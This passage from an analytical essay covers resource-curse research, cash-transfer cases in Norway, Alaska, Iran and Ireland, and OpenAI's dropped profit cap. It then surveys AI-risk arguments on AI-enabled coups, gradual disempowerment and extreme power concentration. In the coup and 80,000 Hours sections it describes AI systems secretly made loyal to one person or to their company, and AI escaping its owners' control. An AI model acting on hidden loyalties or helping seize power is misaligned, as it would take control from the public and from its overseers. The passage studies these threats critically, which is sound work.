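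The main objection to Ross's finding is that he compared different countries, which may have differed before they had oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938, so comparing it with a democracy that has no oil could wrongly suggest that oil made it undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. This method, which statisticians call fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its location or colonial history. They found no evidence that oil had made countries less democratic. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his 2001 article, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects.

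In reply, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that most of those two centuries contain almost no information about oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per person in a year before 1918. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, but governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, they found no strong effect before and a large one afterwards. From 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it.

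They also objected to a simpler count, in which Haber and Menaldo classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as helped or unharmed by their resources because most of the 53 had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy. If democracy scores rose by one point in oil states and four points elsewhere, oil could have held the oil states back by three points even though none of their scores fell.

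Countries whose oil is running out provide another test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their production peaked. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, but 15 years after the peak, democracy scores had risen by 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is fairly strong evidence because the timing of a field's decline depends heavily on geology, although wars and bad government can also cut production.

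Researchers still dispute whether oil wealth hinders democracy, an effect known as the political resource curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect using several measures of democracy and several statistical methods. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a curse when they didn't account for each country's earlier institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, conclude that there is no consensus on a general curse but substantial evidence that oil wealth helps dictators stay in power.

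That narrower claim is the safest one to apply to AI. It suggests that a dictatorship with a large AI income would be harder to remove, but it is little evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers. More recently, Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge oil discoveries have not fundamentally changed its politics.

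Andersen and Ross found that oil began to help dictators when governments took the profits from private companies. This complicates the case for taxing AI developers, because a dictator who taxed AI heavily would gain the same kind of income. Leaving the money with the developers would avoid that problem, but their owners would then have whatever influence it buys. Oil states have always needed human soldiers and police, so a ruler with AI may be able to do more than their history suggests.

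### Norway

Norway already had strong institutions when oil companies found its first big field in 1969. Its parliament had controlled the government since 1884, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. It also had competent tax officials, independent courts and a free press, so politicians would have had trouble hiding it if they wasted or stole the oil money.

Norway's government set up an investment fund for its oil revenue in 1990. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect, a British magazine. The main parties have agreed that the government should normally spend no more than the fund's expected return, which they put at 3% a year after inflation. That comes to about $11,700 a year per citizen, close to Nayebi's benchmark of $12,000 per American adult. Norwegians receive it as pensions, hospitals and other public services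 rather than as a dividend cheque.

Norway's 3% rule is a political agreement that parliament can set aside, as it did during the pandemic. The rule has lasted because voters and parties support it. Norwegians also pay high taxes on their wages and spending, so the government still needs them to work, and they have a reason to watch how it spends. If AI replaced most workers, a fund like Norway's could still pay for hospitals, but the government would no longer depend on its citizens for the rest of its budget.

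Prospect argues that the fund has also made Norway reluctant to restrict the industry that pays for it. Norway has done a lot for the environment at home, but it still issues licences to drill in the Arctic. A government that relied on dividends from AI developers might likewise hesitate to pass a safety law that would reduce their profits, and voters whose payments depended on those profits might hesitate to support it.

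### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays its oil money directly to residents. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without amending the constitution again. The fund's earnings go into a separate account, which the legislature can spend.

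The Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula for the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend. The fund's managers add up its net income over five years and take 21% of the total. The state divides half of that equally among eligible residents as dividends. If the fund earned $30 billion over five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $5,000. Averaging over five years keeps a single bad year on the stock market from eliminating the payment.

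The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The payment became so popular that politicians were afraid to touch the fund's earnings. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of those earnings on government after paying the dividends, and 83% said no.

Then oil prices collapsed, and the state had a huge deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to $696 million. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of the legislature, which met in July but did not vote on it.

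A serving state senator and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently set aside the fund's income for dividends, so the money should be paid by formula every year without being subject to a veto. The court disagreed because the constitution forbids setting aside state revenue for a special purpose, and the amendment exempted money going into the fund but not money coming out. Without another amendment, the court wrote, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

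McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, says the Alaska Supreme Court's ruling depended on reading "provided" in the amendment to mean "supplied", which he thinks is not how voters would have understood it. McGee was a lawyer for three residents who supported the losing side. But the legislature had voted to transfer the money every year since 1982, apparently because it suspected that the constitution required a vote. So Alaskans had relied on a yearly vote for more than three decades, though many of them probably thought the payment was automatic.

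Voters did react. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost. He couldn't deliver it because the legislature wouldn't make the cuts to schools, universities and health care that a full dividend would have required. Many voters opposed those cuts too. For 2025, Dunleavy proposed about $3,900, and the legislature approved $1,000. That was the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, but that amount bought more than three times as much then.

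Alaska's dividend for 2026, an election year, is $1,200, including a $200 energy payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Votes therefore still give recipients some leverage. The largest payment so far in dollars was $3,284 per resident, including energy relief, in the election year of 2022, when oil prices were high.

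The Alaska Permanent Fund is in good condition. It was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, or roughly $117,000 per resident, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The state can withdraw about 5% of the fund's value a year, or nearly $6,000 per resident. Most of that now goes to public services, and the Juneau Empire says the fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations. Alaska has no state income tax, so a larger dividend means either a new tax or less money for schools.

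People also use Alaska to predict whether recipients of a UBI would stop working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. The paper found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, but that others spent their dividends locally, which created jobs.

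The dividend is too small to show how people behave when they live on a transfer. A family of four with $80,000 from other sources gets less than 6% of its income from the dividend, compared with 90% for the couple in Ohio. The local jobs that dividends create also depend on shops and restaurants hiring people when they get busier. If they bought machines instead, the same spending would not raise employment.

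### Iran's cash payments

Iran came closer to a payment that people could live on. For years the government had sold fuel, electricity and bread far below their market value, and richer families gained most because they used more energy. In December 2010 it raised those prices sharply and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) estimated that the payments came to about 29% of the median household's income and found no sign that people worked less overall, although some young people did.

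The government fixed the payment in rials and had no rule for raising it. International sanctions then cut Iran's oil exports, and the currency fell. By 2017 consumer prices had roughly tripled and the payment was still 455,000 rials, so it bought about a third as much as it had at first, though nobody had needed to vote for a cut or announce one.

The payments had also cost more than the higher prices brought in, and the government borrowed to cover part of the gap. In 2014 it asked better-off families to give up their share. More than 70 million people signed up to keep receiving the money, and only about 2.4 million declined. The government later removed several million richer people from the list. In 2022 it introduced a new payment several times as large in rials, but only to compensate people for higher food prices as it ended another subsidy.

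Iran's government was afraid to take the payment away openly but could let inflation reduce its value. Sanctions caused much of that inflation, and prices would probably not triple in seven years in a rich country with a stable currency.

### Ireland's largest taxpayers

Ireland depends heavily on a few foreign companies for tax revenue, though the money goes into the general budget and no one gets a separate payment. Its corporation tax receipts rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple. The ten largest payers have paid more than half of this tax every year since 2020. In 2024, three companies paid about 46% of it, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog. The tax authority doesn't name them, but analysts generally think they are Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly.

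Those three companies paid nearly €13 billion, which was about €2,400 for every person in Ireland and roughly an eighth of all the tax the government collected. Much of the profit that Ireland taxes comes from patents and software, which, unlike an oil field, a company can move to another country by signing some contracts. An AI developer could do the same with the rights to its models. The US Congress, over which Irish voters have no say, could also change American tax law so that these companies report more of their profits in the United States.

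Apple's back taxes suggest how such dependence might affect a government. In 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax benefits and must collect €13 billion from it. Ireland and Apple both fought the decision, and Ireland only took the money permanently after the EU's highest court ruled against them in 2024. Irish ministers said they had treated Apple like any other company and wanted to protect the country's reputation for predictable taxes. But a government that spent eight years trying not to receive about €2,500 per citizen probably also feared losing much more.

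So far the companies have stayed, and Ireland has become much richer. It has also begun to save part of the tax in an investment fund, which will keep earning money if a large taxpayer leaves. Ireland's experience still shows that a democracy can come to rely on three firms within about ten years without anyone planning it.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI once promised to limit how much its investors could make. When OpenAI's nonprofit created a company to raise money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and said later investors would have lower caps. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have brought in $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

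In May 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the caps. He said they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on profits above the caps and got its 26% stake instead.

The exchange could be a good or bad deal for the foundation, depending on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published the total of the caps, so the figures below assume that investors and employees could have received $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything.

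| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the stake is worth more than the old promise if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the old promise is worth more, and the gap widens as OpenAI's value rises. The foundation will also receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would close part of the gap. But OpenAI has already removed the cap, which would have paid out most if a few AI developers came to earn a large part of all income.

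Investors had pushed for the change. If OpenAI did not restructure, some could ask for their money back, and the Japanese company SoftBank could reduce its investment by billions of dollars. The deal also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. After talks with them, OpenAI gave up a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but the attorneys general did not insist on keeping the caps. The public, which was supposed to benefit from the excess, had no contract with OpenAI and could not sue to enforce the promise.

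### Who could cut the payment?

| | Who could reduce the money | What protected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliament | Voters, and an agreement between parties | It has lasted |
| Alaska | The governor and legislature | Voters, but no constitutional right | A veto halved it in 2016, and its size now changes with each year's budget |
| Iran | The government, by doing nothing | Fear of public anger | Inflation took about two thirds of its value by 2017 |
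| Ireland | The companies, or the US Congress | The cost and trouble of moving | It has grown |
| OpenAI | The company's board, under pressure from investors | Two state attorneys general | The company replaced the promise with shares |

Alaska's constitution protected the Permanent Fund much better than the dividend. Nobody has spent the principal, which is larger than ever, but residents receive about a quarter of what their governor proposed in 2025. A public wealth fund for AI could likewise be very large while paying people very little, unless the law also guaranteed the payment and specified how it should grow.

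Voters had some power in Alaska, and even Iran's rulers were wary of public anger. This made the payments hard to abolish but did not stop them from losing value. Alaskans had to choose between dividends and schools, and enough of them cared about the schools that no majority would restore the dividend in full. Such disagreements will be common wherever the same pool of money has to pay for everything. They would be less damaging in a country whose AI income was growing quickly, because it could spend more on both dividends and public services.

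The people affected had the least say when a company made the decision. Neither the Irish government nor Irish voters can order Microsoft to stay, and OpenAI's intended beneficiaries included billions of people who had never heard of the cap. Still, most households in Alaska, Iran and Ireland had earnings to fall back on, which the couple in Ohio would not have.

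## What do AI risk writers mean by concentration of power?

Some writers on AI risk fear that a person who controlled enough AI could cancel elections and stop opponents from suing. Alaska's governor could do neither in 2016, though he could halve the state's dividend. Other writers fear that most people would lose their influence without anyone seizing it. These writers disagree about who would gain power and how large a role money would play.

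| Argument | Who gains power | Does anyone have to intend it? | What part does wealth play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A ruler, a general or the head of an AI developer | Yes | It helps, but control of AI matters more |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems and the organisations that rely on them | No | People lose influence as their share of spending falls |
| Extreme power concentration | A handful of people in companies or governments | Only on some routes | It is one of three causes |
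| Capture by the very rich | Owners of AI companies and their suppliers | No | It is the main cause |
| Existing corporate power | Large technology companies | They pursue it as ordinary business | It is both a cause and a result |

### Seizing power without helpers

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. Yoon was the army's lawful commander, but he still needed soldiers to obey him.

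Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. Someone who wants to take over a country illegally needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to keep the government running and technical staff to maintain its equipment. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the public. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one person, that person would not have to persuade anybody.

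Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%. If obedient machines replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so the real odds would differ, but plotters would still gain from needing fewer people.

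Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to get such control. A head of government could openly require AI systems to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could secretly make its systems loyal to him, and they might stay loyal after the army or civil service adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to out-plan everyone else.

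Seizing power with AI requires someone who wants power and controls the right systems. Wealth alone isn't enough, and it isn't necessary either, since a general on an ordinary salary could do it if he controlled those systems. The heads of AI developers are potential plotters mainly because of the systems their companies build, though building them takes a great deal of money.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as Hadshar acknowledges in *Extreme power concentration*, her 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She hopes armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but thinks rivalry between countries could make them hurry.

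Replacing soldiers with machines could also make a coup harder. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons. So the danger depends more on who trains the machines and who can inspect them than on how many soldiers they replace.

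People plotting to seize power would also have to trust their AI. A plotter who had replaced all his human helpers with AI would have nobody to turn to if the systems stopped obeying him. That risk might deter him, but if he went ahead, he could end up handing the country to machines that nobody controlled.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people's work and cooperation, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed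 its people in this way.

A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work. Nobody from the farm to the café has to care whether a particular customer gets a drink. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and labour's share of output at about 60%, although official measures for late 2026 put labour's share at around half. If AI did the work, customers would no longer earn wages from it, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

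Suppose two accounting firms use AI. One pays a person to check every set of accounts, and the other lets the AI file them unchecked. The second firm is faster and cheaper, so clients move to it until the first firm copies it or closes. This reduces human control, though neither owner intended it to.

Firms also have other reasons to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system quickly, while a person needs years to become an accountant. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. Students who expect machines to take over accounting will choose other subjects, which leaves firms with fewer people to hire and makes automation more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over many decisions as well as tasks, including which suppliers a company uses, whom it hires and where it invests.

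AI risk writers distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can be comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a UBI, but have less and less say over what the economy does. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households spend 70 of them. If output grows tenfold and household spending doubles to 140, households can buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 14%. Most businesses now sell to other customers, such as AI companies that want chips and power stations.

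In the absolute kind, people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Suppose the Ohio family's income doubled from $30,000 to $60,000, but AI companies bid so much for land and energy that the cost of the family's housing, food and heating rose from $15,000 to $75,000 a year. The family would be destitute even if films and medical advice cost almost nothing. A transfer that rose with the price of necessities would prevent this for as long as somebody kept paying it.

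Some later work focuses on absolute disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and its flowchart runs from widespread AI use through job losses to people being unable to meet basic needs. An adequate income transfer would interrupt that sequence, but it would not prevent relative disempowerment, which can happen while everyone is getting richer.

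### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, customs and art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things could keep such a belief going even as it harmed the people who held it.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, which became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies could take on the same character. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little actual harm. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone planning it, but it is weak evidence that AI will take over human culture.

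Like the intelligence curse, the argument about governments in "Gradual Disempowerment" rests on the state's declining need for taxpayers and soldiers. The paper adds that AI could draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand. Citizens would then need another AI system to explain an official decision they wanted to challenge. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to find out what the law was and how to change it.

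Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, government and culture can run in either direction, so a healthy government might not correct the economy, and a healthy culture might not correct the government. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that gets rich by replacing workers can pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them. If the Ohio couple got most of their news from an AI developer's chatbot, the developer could also influence how they voted on its taxes.

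If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying things, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would then depend on the government staying responsive to them just when it needed them less. The government would also gain power over the people who lived on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues don't reject redistribution for this reason, but they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

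### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as far too passive. His main complaint is that the paper considers only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects some feedback to counteract this, because people who see themselves losing influence form movements, elect different governments and refuse to use products.

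People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Accountants who expected to lose their jobs within five years might strike, or help elect a party that required human accountants, before AI could do all their work. Jedlička calls an upheaval a "social singularity" if people cause it because they expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not that AI has arrived. He thinks such reactions could slow automation, reverse it or make countries diverge.

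Jedlička's criticism is persuasive against treating gradual disempowerment as the likely result of leaving present trends alone, but less persuasive as a reason to feel safe. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence government and opinion. That answer is weak for the early years, when most people still have jobs and can strike, but stronger for the later ones. Resistance can also fail, and a government that crushed a revolt against automation might end up with more power than it would have gained gradually. Jedlička himself aims to widen the range of futures people consider, and he doesn't claim the good ones are likely.

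Another objection is that companies have human owners. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners keep control, and the result is rule by a few people. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about that, but they think AI systems themselves could end up with much of the power.

Competition between owners gives some support to their view. Suppose two investment funds each start with half of a country's capital and earn 20% a year. The first spends half its returns on housing and schools for ordinary people, and the second reinvests everything. After 20 years, the first owns only about 15% of the capital. The economy increasingly serves the fund that spends nothing on people, though neither fund's managers wanted to make anyone powerless.

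But the larger fund still has an owner, who could start spending the money whenever she liked. She would lose control too only if the fund's AI disobeyed her, or if the fund's business became too fast and complicated for her to direct. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. That requires more assumptions than the claim that people without capital would lose influence, so the case for most people losing influence is stronger than the case for all of humanity losing it.

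### A few people making every important decision

80,000 Hours uses "extreme concentration of power" to mean a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. It treats this as a problem in its own right, whether it begins with a coup or with money. Its profile names three causes. People could use AI to seize institutions, a few could become so rich that institutions no longer restrained them, or most people could lose the ability to understand events and organise a response. The last cause, which the profile calls "epistemic interference", includes secrecy, biased AI advisers and personalised persuasion.

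An invented story in the profile combines all three. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists do. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council makes the main decisions about military AI and income redistribution. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's AI forecasts economic collapse and he drops the proposal. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly, but they don't need to because their systems already draft and assess most of the council's proposals.

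Nobody in the story cancels an election or stops a payment. The executives intend to gain influence, and some of their AI systems secretly favour the company, but most of the officials who help them are trying to keep ahead of China. The story is useful for showing how the causes could work together, but it is not evidence that they would, and it depends on very rapid improvement in AI after 2029.

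The profile describes three economic routes to such a world. One is the intelligence curse, in which governments lose their financial reasons to serve the public. 80,000 Hours adds that elections might become too infrequent to have much influence. If an economy doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold over a four-year term, and voters would be judging decisions made when the country was very different.

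Power could also become concentrated if one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world's income and doubles its income every year, while everyone else's grows by 3% a year. It would have 99% of all income after about 14 years. If its income grew by 20% a year instead, this would take about 60 years, which would give rivals and governments much more time to react.

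No company yet earns 1% of the world's income, according to the profile. A company on this path would have to buy chips, energy and land from others, who would raise their prices and grow too. It would need to keep competitors from copying its AI for years, although open-weight models were only a few months behind the leaders in 2026. A country with its own mines, factories and army would have a better chance than a company.

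Finally, whoever led in AI might reach resources in space first and be able to defend them. This would matter only if being first gave a lasting advantage, and the profile says that isn't clear. It describes all three economic routes as quite speculative.

80,000 Hours also considers arguments that concentrated power might be less harmful than it sounds, but doesn't find them compelling. The arguments are that a single AI developer wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to beat a competitor, and a single dominant country would have no rival to fight. Rulers who felt completely secure would also have less reason to torture dissidents, and could afford to make everyone rich. 80,000 Hours objects that people with unchecked power could also be cruel or stop caring, and nobody could remove them. An AI-run government could even keep a dictator's policies in place after his death.

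Attempts to prevent concentration of power could backfire too. Giving officials more authority over AI companies would make it harder for a company executive to take over, but easier for a president. The profile therefore favours measures that limit both, such as checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the best models.

It also points out that most people who are powerful now would lose if one small group gained control. Bankers, generals, newspaper owners and rival AI developers would have reasons to resist, as long as they saw what was happening in time. This is a good reason to think complete concentration is unlikely, but a weaker reason to rule out milder forms, in which a few hundred rich people and officials share power and most voters have little influence.

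### A warning from inside the industry

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks great fortunes could undermine democracy without a coup. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. He thinks that if that need disappeared, a small group could control government policy through its wealth. He worries that this is already beginning.

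Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth equaled about 2% of America's annual output. The same fraction today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. He thinks AI companies, chip makers and businesses built on AI could together earn $3 trillion a year in revenue and be worth $30 trillion, and that some personal fortunes could then run well into the trillions.

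Fortunes of that size would require concentrated ownership as well as valuable companies. If Anthropic were worth $10 trillion and its seven founders together still owned 10% of it, they would have an average of about $140 billion each. Someone who owned a fifth of a company that size would have $2 trillion.

Rockefeller's fortune brought him great influence, but the US Supreme Court still ordered the break-up of his company, Standard Oil, in 1911. Amodei fears that a future government would be less able or willing to do something similar. He notes that data centres already account for a substantial part of American growth, which gives the government a reason to protect technology companies, and that those companies have been reluctant to criticise the government.

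His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came out in June. It compares AI companies with the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to govern much of India, and concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. If job losses prove large and permanent, Amodei would support a long-term income for many workers, perhaps a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

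In between, he told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that who ended up leading the companies was partly random. Chance may explain how these leaders began, but they stay in control more deliberately, as the founders' special voting share at Anthropic shows.

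Amodei has a large personal interest in these questions. His company would gain if investors believed that AI would soon transform the economy, and it might gain from rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his June proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, whose developers compete with Anthropic. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups most likely to misuse AI to take power, and AI companies fourth, behind democracies and other countries with large data centres.

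But some of what he recommends would cost him money. He supports higher taxes on the rich and possibly on AI companies in particular, though these would cost him nothing until they became law. Like Anthropic's other founders, he has also pledged most of his wealth to charity. These positions make it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but its remedies for concentrated power are thin. Amodei asks companies to stay out of political alliances and hopes that taxes and a revival of philanthropy will address much of the remaining problem. He also writes that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth. Ten months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public but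 kept the founders' special voting share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still check the founders' power, but the fraction of their votes they have kept is far larger than the fraction of their wealth they have promised to keep.

### Power that companies already have

The AI Now Institute is an American research group that studies the technology industry. In *Artificial Power* (2025), its researchers Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that large technology firms are already using AI to strengthen their hold over workers, customers and governments. They think asking whether a chatbot is useful distracts from asking whether its maker should have so much unaccountable power.

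These writers say the biggest firms control the data, computing power and access to customers that anyone needs to build or sell AI. A new company often has to rent computers from a firm that sells a competing product, and may have to accept that firm as an investor. Employers, landlords and public agencies then use AI on people who never chose it. For example, software might set a warehouse worker's pace and shifts when no manager can explain its decisions. She has then lost some control over her working life even though her employer still needs her labour.

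Brennan, Kak and Myers West are also suspicious of talk about AGI. If a company promises that its technology will soon cure diseases and end poverty, objections to its electricity use or its treatment of workers can seem petty. Warnings that China might build AGI first have a similar effect on proposals for regulation. They add that companies have invested so much in AI that governments may come to treat them like banks that are too big to fail. They largely agree with Amodei on this, although he runs one of the companies they criticise and they don't share his confidence that AGI is close.

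Their argument needs fewer assumptions than the others because it doesn't depend on anyone building AGI or plotting a coup. Researchers can also check its claims against companies' contracts, prices and lobbying records. But evidence that technology companies exaggerate and abuse their power doesn't show that AI will stay too weak to replace most workers. If AI did replace them, disputes over who controls warehouse workers' schedules would shift to who controls their income.

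Much of what AI Now recommends would help in either case. It wants governments to stop relying on companies to regulate themselves, and workers and local communities to organise against harmful uses of AI. Organising would also produce some of the resistance that Jedlička thinks other writers leave out.

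## Does economic concentration lead to a seizure of power?

Taking over a state requires different things from dominating an economy, so a country where most people live on money from a few AI firms is not necessarily close to a dictatorship. This section compares income dependence with a power seizure and with gradual disempowerment.

| | Income dependence on a few firms | Power seizure | Gradual disempowerment |
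|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The firms' owners | A ruler, a general or the head of an AI developer | AI systems and the organisations that rely on them |
| Speed | Years or decades | Hours or days, after long preparation | Decades |
| Must someone intend it? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it need unequal wealth? | Yes | No | No, though inequality could speed it up |
| Early signs | Wages shrink, and transfers make up more of household income | Leaders demand AI that obeys them personally, or keep the best models to themselves | Households account for less of total spending, and officials can't explain decisions that AI made |
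| Can people reverse it? | Yes, while elections and tax collection work | Perhaps in the first hours, but hardly at all once machines guard the new rulers | Only with difficulty, because there is nobody to remove |

The entries on speed and reversal are guesses, since none of these things has yet happened with advanced AI.

### One without the other

Suppose a country owns its AI through a public fund in which every citizen has an equal share. AI systems run the tax office, the police drones and the monthly payments, and all of them take instructions from the president's office. The president loses an election, calls it fraudulent and has the drones close parliament. He then stops payments to anyone who protests. Wealth was spread evenly before the coup and could formally remain so afterwards.

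Something similar happened in Czechoslovakia in 1948. The government had nationalised the banks, mines and large factories in 1945, so few great private fortunes remained. The Communist Party led the government and controlled the interior ministry, which ran the police. When most of the non-communist ministers resigned in protest at the party packing the police with its supporters, the communists used the police and armed workers to take full control. They didn't need to be rich to do this, because they had enough people who would follow their orders.

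Ownership can also be concentrated without a seizure of power. Suppose three firms own 80% of a country's capital, and parliament takes half their profits to fund income support that rises with output. Tax inspectors can read the firms' accounts, and a chief executive who bribes one goes to prison. After an election, the new government raises the tax to 55%. The firms object but pay, because their owners, though extremely rich, can't decide how much tax they owe.

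Sweden in the 1970s is a partial example of economic concentration without a seizure of power. Companies in the Wallenberg family's sphere made up about 40% of the value of the Stockholm stock market, and the family controlled many of them through shares with extra votes. Sweden was nevertheless a secure democracy with some of the highest taxes in the world.

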